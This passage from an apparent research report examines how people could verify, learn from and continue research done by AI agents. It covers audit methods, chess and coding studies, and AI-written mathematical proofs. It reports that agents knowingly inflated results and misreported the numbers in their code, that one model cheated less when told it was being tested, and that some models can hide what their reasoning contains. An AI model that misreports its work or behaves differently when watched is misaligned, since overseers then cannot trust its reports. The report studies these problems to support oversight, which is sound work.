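Even unpenalised reasoning is an incomplete record. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but that nobody knew it when the model was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. A laboratory that has stored an AAR's weights could run newer tests on it years later to decide how far to trust its old reasoning, although a high score would show only that the model could have hidden something.

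### What each check can catch

Comparing reports with code, committing to descriptions before the results are known, and reproducing the work independently each catch some of these errors but miss others.

| Problem with the report | Comparing it with code and logs | Fixing the description before results | Independent reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings or data differ from those used | Yes | No | Yes, if the reproducer works from the report and not the agent's code |
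| The score is the best of many similar runs | Yes, if the logs are complete | Only if the description also fixes the number of runs | Yes, given enough new runs |
| The mechanism described contributes little | Rarely | No | Only if the reproducer also tests the method without it |
| The agent changed its reasons or goal after seeing the results | Only if earlier versions survive | Yes | No |
| The agent presents an existing idea as new | Sometimes, from its reasoning | No, unless a reviewer checks the literature | No |
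| The conclusion goes beyond the evidence | No | Partly, if the description includes what would count against it | Only if the reproducer designs a stronger test |

Comparing a report with the code is the most direct check, and an AI can do much of it, as the monitor did for the mini-papers in Anthropic's August study. A tentative post by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows why this check is needed. The model Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat on a set of programming tasks. An automatic grader flagged some of its solutions, but the model's explanations were so reassuring that peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader. In fact, the code contained slightly different numbers from those the model had reported, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did.

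This experience supports a rule in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), which proposes a procedure for checking AI-produced research. The auditor sees only the original claims, their source and the finished code or analysis, not the builder's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict. In Epoch's test, however, the reasoning revealed that the agents had knowingly inflated their results and borrowed ideas. A laboratory could have one auditor compare the claims with the code before another reads the reasoning and logs.

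Eigner and colleagues also distinguish a claim from the artefact that tests it, such as a program or statistical script. A script may run without errors and still test something other than the claim, for instance because it excludes part of the data. They would have the auditor restate in plain words exactly what the script does and compare that with the report's claim. The auditor would also change one assumption or piece of data at a time and rerun the check. If the result stays the same when the claim implies it should change, the check never depended on that item. A similar test would have exposed the empty mechanisms in Epoch's study, because removing them would barely have changed the score.

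Fixing the description in advance prevents an agent from replacing its original claim with an easier one. For this reason, Eigner and colleagues freeze the list of claims before any tool checks them. But fixing the description does little to improve the research itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the project on tables, it registered its hypotheses but tested them with experiments too small to be conclusive.

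Independent reproduction is the best protection against lucky results. In the earlier example, new runs of the useless method would average 50, and the gain would disappear. Reproduction requires sufficiently complete records. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an autonomous system that released its plans, event logs, claims, reviews and code alongside its five papers. The release also included instructions for retrieving outside data and a way to confirm that the files are the same. But the AI reviewers read only the papers, so their ratings don't show whether the papers matched those records.

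Rerunning the agent's own code has limited value because it will repeat any mistake in the code. In the Princeton study, one agent supplied a single script that reproduced all its results. Running that script could confirm the numbers but would not make the conclusion any sounder. Eigner and colleagues therefore want each checking tool to start from the written claim and never from another tool's code. They also warn that agreement between AI systems is not evidence that they understood a claim correctly, since they may all misread it in the same way. We could trust an AAR's results more if a person, or at least a differently trained model, rebuilt the experiment from the report. That would take longer, but it would also show whether the report contained enough for a successor to continue the work.

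None of these checks reliably catches poor judgment. AI reviewers in the Princeton study raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the most damaging ones among many minor ones. The agents then treated them all as similarly important. Nearly all the AI reviewers' verdicts were rejections, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that the reviewers could recognise a good one. A laboratory would still need experts to decide which objections are fatal. Eigner and colleagues also leave disputed readings and serious mismatches to people, though they demonstrated their procedure on only two mathematical claims.

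An agent may also behave better when told that someone is checking. On one task built to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. If AARs write more honestly under announced audits, those audits will make the rest of the archive look more reliable than it is. A laboratory would learn more by checking ordinary records chosen at random after the agents have filed them.

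## Experiments on people learning from AI and continuing its work

Even an accurate record is little use unless people can learn enough from it to carry on the work. No experiment seems to have tested this with AI-produced alignment research. The closest experiments are in board games, where people studied systems that play better than they do, and in programming, where people had to understand or extend code that AI helped write.

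### Learning from stronger players of chess and Go

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters some of what AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero produces no explanations of its play, so the team searched the network's internal activity for patterns linked to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI could learn the idea from examples. They then made puzzles from positions in which these patterns were prominent.

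Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles without help. They then saw AlphaZero's move for each puzzle, with some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts, again without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, so together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group, so easier puzzles in the later stage or practice alone might explain the improvement. But the scoring was strict. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on a new puzzle but chose a different one, and they got no credit for this.

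The players' comments are better evidence of learning than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated it to that square. After seeing this, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn move helped and how White might attack the pawn later. This player had solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept but solved two of the four new ones. Another grandmaster, working on a concept that favours space over material, found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one. Schut and colleagues thought this concept might need more examples.

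The experiment suggests that people can recover some of the tacit knowledge in a model's weights without relying on the model's account of it, which would be useful after a withdrawal. But the grandmasters already knew chess extremely well, and Schut and colleagues relied on their ability to generalise from a few examples. People who had stopped doing alignment research themselves might get much less from a similar exercise.

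Evidence from Go covers far more people but is less controlled. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo appeared, perhaps partly because they played more novel moves.

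The players could study AlphaGo's published games, which are like a finished research record. Once strong Go programs became available, they could also enter a position and see how a program rated each alternative move, which is more like questioning an AAR that the laboratory still trusts. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves prompted discussion among players. It also compares how closely 357 Korean professionals matched an AI's choices before and after such programs were available. An overall improvement since 2016 could have come from the games, the programs or both, so it is only weak evidence that people can learn from a record alone.

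### Extending code that AI helped to write

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how people continue AI's work. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, and two phases with different people in each.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, producing 76 programs. They used AI assistants only if they preferred working with them. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI, but this may partly reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

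The second phase was a randomised trial. Each of 75 new developers received one of the first-phase programs and had to add another feature to it. Some of the programs had been written with AI and others without it, but nobody in this phase could use AI. The new developers did not know who had written the code. Timing ended when they submitted their program, so the times include any tidying up they chose to do. Borg and colleagues counted only programs that passed a set of acceptance tests.

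Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the study does not rule out a large speedup or a moderate slowdown. The finished code was of similar quality, scoring 8.49 and 8.44 on an automated scale from 1 to 10.

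Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the 75 they had, the chance was about 57%. The timings are also rough, because nearly half of the participants across both phases took breaks and many of them had to estimate how long they had worked.

The result is mildly reassuring about AI-assisted code, but the study was run in late 2024, before coding agents were common. A person had directed the AI and usually understood the program. The trial also compared code from different origins, while a laboratory planning for losing access to its AI needs to compare different records of the same work.

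People often extend code that agents wrote. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) examined about 3,200 changes to more than 1,000 files in popular software projects. People made the large majority of the changes to AI-generated files, most often to add features. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) looked separately at code from Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision, and found that people made 85.7% of the later modifications to it.

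Some of those people probably had help from an agent. When *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* also counted changes that credited an agent as co-author, the human share for agent code as a whole fell from 87.7% to 83.7%, and developers don't always record an agent's help. These figures show that people still help maintain agents' code, but not that they could maintain it without AI.

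Agents themselves seem to find agent-written code harder to build on. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four leading agents on tasks that depended on earlier code, and they solved up to 13.1% fewer when an agent had written that code than when a person had. Standard measures of maintainability mostly failed to explain the difference. Subtler changes, such as how the code handled errors and checked its inputs, predicted it better. People who take over the code may not have the same difficulties, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that a good maintainability score means the code will be easy to work with.

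### What people learn while AI does the work

The developers in *Echoes of AI* inherited code from strangers. After a withdrawal, some researchers would instead continue projects they had supervised, and might expect to understand them reasonably well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this situation with 54 computer science students.

The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game resembling tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that could only explain syntax and give short generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code and had up to 20 minutes to extend it with help from only the chatbot. The extensions included a reset button and a new way to win.

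Students who had used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood their code less well. The difference in comprehension was large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations. It varied a good deal by type of question:

| What the question asked | Correct, agent group | Correct, chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their program | 59% | 96% |
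| What a piece of their code was for | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if part of their code changed | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first type of question, so students in the agent group could barely recognise their own programs. But they predicted the effect of a change about as well as the other students, and predicting such effects is arguably closer to what someone extending the code has to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

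The two groups did about equally well on the extension. After adjusting for the students' background knowledge, the agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Using a statistical model, Balepur and colleagues estimated that starting from a better program raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, while understanding the program less well lowered it by about 20. They had randomised only which tool each student used, so this breakdown rests on correlations. If the breakdown is right, people may be able to continue an AI's project for a while because the AI left it in good condition, but may struggle when they reach a part that needs more understanding.

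Careful review seemed to help. The seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes let edits through automatically. But the careful reviewers knew more about web programming beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Approving an AAR's experiments one by one might therefore teach people something about the research, but probably less than running some themselves.

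Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found a smaller gap when they tested whether people could check code. Each of 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The experimenter then planted errors in the first two programs and in a finished version of the third, and participants looked for them. On average, participants worked 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written alone than in the code they had written with the chatbot. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had a significantly worse understanding.

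Each program was a single function, and participants returned to it within the same session. The gap might be wider for a project of thousands of lines that people had last looked at months earlier. Or it might be narrower, since people forget their own code too.

Participants in both experiments were not told in advance that they would have to work on the code again. Oertel and colleagues cite earlier work by Grinschgl and colleagues which suggests that such a warning matters. People who stored information outside their heads did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. When they knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to store the information externally. If the same applies to research, a laboratory could help people retain more by telling them that they will periodically have to continue an AAR's project without the AAR.

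People who take over a project also need general skills they may have stopped practising or never learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 experienced Python programmers to complete two short tasks with a library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

Anthropic, where the study originated, reports that participants who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The difference given in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points or about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, perhaps because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Debugging is also one of the first things a successor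 would have to do if an inherited method failed on a new model.

How people used the assistant seemed to make a large difference. The four participants who had it write all their code finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as people with no AI, and took only two or three minutes longer than the first group. The two who generated code and then questioned the assistant about it also did well. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so more capable or curious people may simply have asked better questions.

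Other experiments have found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled studies, AI repeatedly improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unassisted ability unchanged or worse, depending on how they interact with it. These effects come from short sessions, and nobody has measured how several years of supervising AARs would affect a researcher's ability to run an alignment project.

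### How these tasks differ from alignment research

None of these experiments tested whether people could reproduce an AI's results. Most tested some form of checking or extending, and all of them had a way to mark the answers:

| Study | What it tested | Was AI available during the test? | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | Extending an idea to new chess positions | No | Agreement with AlphaZero's move |
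| Borg and colleagues | Extending a stranger's code | No | Acceptance tests, time and code quality |
| Balepur and colleagues | Extending one's own code | Only for help with syntax | A list of 12 required behaviours |
| Oertel and colleagues | Checking code | Supplied only for the earlier programming | Planted errors found and time taken |
| Shen and Tamkin | Skills needed for both checking and extending | No | A quiz with a marking scheme |

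The Go studies come closest to testing whether people can extend an AI's work, because players had to apply what they had learned in new matches. But the players could still study with AI programs between matches.

Alignment research usually provides much slower and less reliable feedback than chess or programming. A chess player can check a move against a strong engine within seconds, and a game ends with a clear result. A developer can run the tests and see which ones fail. Someone who inherits an AAR's argument about corrigibility has no test to run. If they inherit a method for reducing deception, they can run a benchmark, but the method may have taught the model to do well on the benchmark without stopping it from deceiving people elsewhere.

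Good feedback can make up for poor understanding. The developers in the second phase of *Echoes of AI* could revise a change until it passed the tests, without ever learning why the first developer had organised the code that way. A researcher without such tests would depend more on knowing the reasons behind the work. The study's finding of no clear disadvantage is therefore weaker evidence about alignment research than about ordinary software, and weakest about conceptual questions.

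The experiments also involved little material. The recipe application started with about 2,500 lines of code, and most developers extended it within five hours. Anthropic's August study alone produced 1,601 methods. Someone taking over that project would have to choose what to read before understanding any of it, which no participant in these experiments had to do.

Researchers seem to have directly compared different records of the same unfinished work only with AI successors. Liu and colleagues did so in their experiment on fuller research records. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupts coding agents at 181 points and has other agents take over. Every successor gets the original task and the code as it stood. One gets nothing else, while others also get the first agent's full log, a written summary or a note with fixed headings. At 61 of the 181 points, the task was already complete and the successor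 only had to avoid breaking the code. Recognising that work is finished could be just as important for people, who might otherwise spend weeks redoing an experiment that an AAR had already settled.

A laboratory could run a similar comparison with people. It might recruit 24 alignment researchers who had never seen the projects and form 12 pairs matched on a short skills test. Each pair would spend a week on each of three projects that AARs had left unfinished. They would get only the code and its score for one project, the code and a mini-paper for another, and a full record with failed runs, reasons and known limits for the third. Each type of record would be used equally often with each project. The pairs would have to reproduce the main result, find an error planted in the record and adapt the method to a model on which it failed. Judges who didn't know which record a pair had received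 would score the work, and the laboratory would count from the logs how often each pair repeated an experiment the AAR had already tried. The researchers would need computers without access to AI, and probably screen recording too, because in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, three weeks of work would cost $432,000 plus computing. With 12 pairs, the study would reliably detect only large differences between the records, but a laboratory deciding whether to make every AAR keep a full record would mainly want to know whether the difference is large.

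## How mathematicians have taken up AI-written proofs

In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs much faster than people could understand them, and mathematicians had to decide what to do with the results. Their response shows how experts deal with a large body of research that they did not do themselves but have good reason to think correct. It was not a designed experiment, though, and the mathematicians still had AI to help them.

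### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made publishable progress on fewer than one in ten.

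OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Errors can spread before anyone has read the first paper carefully, so people who take over AI research need to know which results depend on which.

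Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results came with formal proofs in Lean. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, put the share at about 45% of the papers. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. For most of the 372 problems, then, readers had a paper and perhaps some Lean code, but no account of how the model found the result.

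A day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, but one day is too short for this to mean much. The experience of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, is more informative. She had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique does.

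That evening Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component of the proof guaranteed, and Astra had to combine claims from across the paper to answer. These are one person's first impressions, but hardly anyone could have been better prepared to read the proof. If people had already withdrawn from AI, Moshkovitz would have had to piece those claims together alone.

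OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results. People will therefore do much of the explaining for the results it had already released.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A Lean proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even contains definitions of "odd" and "even", a precise statement of the theorem and a series of steps. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms or from something already proved. The reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, so after a withdrawal people could keep relying on a theorem even if they no longer trusted the AI that proved it.

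When an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none that had a Lean certificate.

But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from the one in the paper. Eigner and colleagues describe examples collected by Bastounis and colleagues. If a translation replaces "odd" with "prime", the result may still compile. Lean also defines the lowest number in an empty set as 0, so a theorem about a quantity that doesn't exist can look sensible. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

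Lean will also accept a correct statement proved by a different argument from the one in the paper. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who wants to reuse the paper's method may spend weeks studying an argument that nobody has checked.

Even a faithful formal proof may not convey the idea behind it. It has to include every step, and nothing in the language distinguishes the one step that took real insight from thousands of routine ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about two and a half years to finish it, and would probably still not understand it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

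Three days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson notes that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a somewhat different bound.

Formal proofs can help people find their way around an argument. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had doubts about one of his theorems, challenged others to formalise it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections. According to Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, the team also simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for navigating "the thick jungle that this proof is". De Moura, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), compares a mathematician using Lean to a program manager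 who plans a project's structure while people around the world fill in the holes.

A team that inherited a large formal proof could divide it up in the same way. Each member could repair or shorten one part, and Lean would reject any change that broke the rest. This approach would help less with deciding what to prove next. Commelin's team could also question the person who wrote the proof, an advantage that people taking over from a distrusted AI would lack.

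### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point and compute a new one using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed in a small region around that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map can reverse the original everywhere.

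An AI found a map for which this fails. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced it on 20 July 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5. The map takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
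- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm in moments. Yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second point, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement.

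None of this explains why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that it looks unlikely in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The determinant could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms, and they all cancel, although a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have had little chance of finding the map.

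Others had already explained the map in geometric terms. Tao rewrote the explanation with as little advanced algebra and as few coincidences as possible, starting from the multiplication of simple polynomials:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic polynomial *Q* to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been *L*. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, and nobody can recover the original pair from the cubic alone.
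2. Now suppose someone knows the original pair and changes the cubic very slightly. Its roots move only a little, so it is still clear which one belongs to *L*, provided that *L* and *Q* had no root in common. Multiplication is then reversible locally but not globally, apart from one complication. Doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged, and Tao removes this freedom with an extra equation that also rules out shared roots.
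3. The result is a map between four-dimensional spaces, but its starting space is not the ordinary kind that the conjecture is about. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice. There are essentially three types of slice, and for exactly one of them a polynomial change of variables turns the starting space into ordinary three-dimensional space.

After a simple change of coordinates, this construction gives the AI's map. It also explains why three points share a destination. In Tao's coordinates, that destination represents the cubic *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which factors as *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2). Each of the three points corresponds to choosing a different factor as *L*.

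The explanation separates the easily understood parts of the construction from the lucky part. Steps 1 and 2 rely on familiar facts about roots. Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for step 3 and verified it by calculation. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Someone looking for a counterexample there would know from the explanation that the hard part is probably finding a suitable space, because maps that are reversible only locally are easy to make. With only the formula, they could do little more than try changing its terms.

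Some explanations are less complete. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they did not explain the coefficients, so a reader could not rebuild the map from their account.

Tao's post appeared only a day after the announcement. But the counterexample fits on three lines, other people had already found the main idea, and Tao is among the most accomplished mathematicians alive. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Most people would presumably need much more time to explain a longer result without AI.

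### Checking the unit distance disproof

The Jacobian counterexample is unusual because people can check it without following any argument. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI announced in May 2026, is harder to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with points one unit apart, each point away from the edge is one unit from four others. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, it is one unit from twelve others, because moving 3 spaces in one direction and 4 in the other also leads to a point exactly one unit away. Finer grids can produce even more pairs, but Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids. He expected that, for any exponent above 1, the number of pairs would be less than *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough.

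The conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. A disproof must give a rule for building larger and larger arrangements and show that the number of pairs stays above *n* raised to some fixed exponent greater than 1, so checking it means following a general argument. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

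This kind of checking takes more expert time, but it teaches the experts something. A mathematician who has verified each step of a general argument has at least seen how the parts fit together, whereas someone who computes the Jacobian determinant learns only that it is −2. If a laboratory leaves all the checking to computers and people rely on Lean certificates instead of reading AI proofs, fewer people might learn the methods in those proofs by refereeing them.

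### Taking the results further

Clear cases of people taking an AI-found technique further are hard to find, especially cases where they did so without AI. The fastest follow-up work has instead traced the consequences of a result. *One Tiny Map*, a personal blog post and therefore weak evidence, describes how Aragon spent the day after the Jacobian announcement working with an AI and a verification tool to trace what else the counterexample affected. The AI at first disputed that the conjecture was false.

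Tracing consequences can be quick because it doesn't require understanding the counterexample. If mathematicians have already shown that another conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, that conjecture is now false too, and nobody has to know how Fable found the map. Reusing the construction in a new problem requires something like Tao's explanation. People who take over from AI researchers could probably start quickly too, by applying finished results, and slow down when they needed to change a method.

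Experts may also prefer to replace an AI's method. Moshkovitz, as quoted by Aaronson, called the construction in the Unique Games proof "alien craziness" but thought there might be a proof based on a more natural construction. Knowing that the theorem is true would make looking for such a proof less risky. But finding it would be new research, and the AI's record would help only a little.

All of these results were less than seven months old in early December 2026, so the lack of clear cases may only mean that mathematicians need more time.

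### Who writes the explanation

The computing needed to find a proof can cost less than the time an expert needs to read it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of ten results whose solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total to find at the company's prices. That would buy about 80 minutes of expert time per result at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers. People turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with its help. The company Axiom divides the work similarly, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom's system writes a complete proof in Lean, sometimes within about 24 hours, and human mathematicians add an academic explanation.

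Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, surveyed AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They proposed that every paper disclose who wrote its explanation, and distinguished three cases:

- AI produces the final text, and people give only direction or a brief review.
- AI writes much of the text, and the authors revise and reorganise it.
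- People construct the explanation themselves, or substantially reorganise it around the main ideas.

Tian and Narayanan found that authors often describe how AI helped find and verify a result in more detail than how they prepared the explanation. The two researchers therefore had to infer some of their ratings. Readers may likewise be unable to tell whether anyone understood an argument well enough to write it up.

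Rewriting an argument also helps check it. Tian and Narayanan point out that it can expose a missing condition, or a program that tests something other than the theorem. They still rate explanation and verification separately, because a well-written explanation may be wrong and people may struggle to follow a verified proof.

They suggest that research may need a two-layer record. One layer would hold the code, certificates and interaction histories in enough detail for AI systems to reproduce and extend the work. The other would explain the ideas, evidence and limitations to people. The layers would have to agree, which may be difficult if different authors or systems write them. If AI were withdrawn, people would also need the second layer to guide them through the first.

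Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta came closer to this with AutoOPT, their system for research on optimisation algorithms, described in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026). AutoOPT first computes the best step sizes for an algorithm numerically. A language model then proposes a general formula and a proof, and Lean checks the proof. In the last stage, people interpret the result and write it up. People approve or revise every stage, and a shared workspace stores the claims, experiments, postponed goals and possible next steps. The workspace is mainly meant to let a later AI session resume the project, but people can inspect it too.

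In one of their examples, researchers already knew the best step sizes for a method called ITEM-f, but only as numerical values. AutoOPT found a formula for the method and a proof that the guaranteed error shrinks by a factor of (1 − √(μ/*L*))² at each step, where μ and *L* are lower and upper limits on how sharply the function curves. If μ is a hundredth of *L*, the factor is 0.81, so the guaranteed error falls by 19% per step. Unlike the numerical values, the formula lets a reader work out this rate for a new problem and see what would make the method faster.

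Each result from such a system could become a paper, but people may get more out of a few papers that draw general lessons from many results. The incentives in academic mathematics don't clearly favour writing such papers. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls announcing a theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never writing down the proof. Bessis hoped somebody else would write it, but thinks that claiming the result removed their reason to, since the credit goes to whoever is first. OpenAI's release claimed results on 372 problems at once. Tian and Narayanan expect that credit may shift towards formulating, verifying and explaining results as discovery becomes automated. A laboratory can solve the problem more easily, by paying some of its researchers to explain what its AARs have found.

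### What carries over to alignment research

Few claims in alignment research can be stated precisely enough for Lean to check. A computer could check Kirchner and colleagues' theorem about the prover-verifier game, but not whether real language models resemble its idealised provers. A claim such as "this model is honest" has no agreed formal definition. Most of the uncertainty in alignment concerns whether a formal statement or a benchmark captures what people care about, and people still have to judge that themselves.

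Some alignment findings resemble the Jacobian counterexample. If an AAR finds a prompt that makes a supposedly honest model lie, researchers can check by running the prompt, even if they distrust the AAR. The claim that no prompt will make the model lie is more like the unit distance problem, since no finite set of examples can settle it, but here nobody has a general proof. People resuming alignment research could therefore soon make good use of the failures an AAR has found, but would have much more trouble with its evidence that a model is safe.

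Mathematicians can also wait to understand a proof. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the result would stay true, and they could use it in other work in the meantime. But an alignment method that nobody understands may stop working on the next model, as one of the April methods apparently did on Claude Sonnet 4. A backlog of unexplained alignment results would therefore probably lose value faster than one of unexplained theorems.

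Tao's post suggests a way to test an AAR's explanation while the AAR is still available. The post's argument ends by recovering the original map, which shows the reader that it omits nothing essential, and Tao marks the one step he could verify but not fully explain. A laboratory could ask an AAR for an explanation in the same form and have a person try to rebuild the method from it. In the earlier sycophancy example, a good explanation would let the reader work out roughly why the reward weight should be 0.3 and estimate the right weight for a different model.

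## Cases of people continuing technical work from written records

People who took research back from an AI they distrusted would not be able to ask it to explain its work, unlike mathematicians in 2026, who could ask an AI to explain its proofs. The closest precedents are cases in which people had to continue technical work after the human experts had retired, died or become hard to reach.

### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

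Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. It became known as the TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

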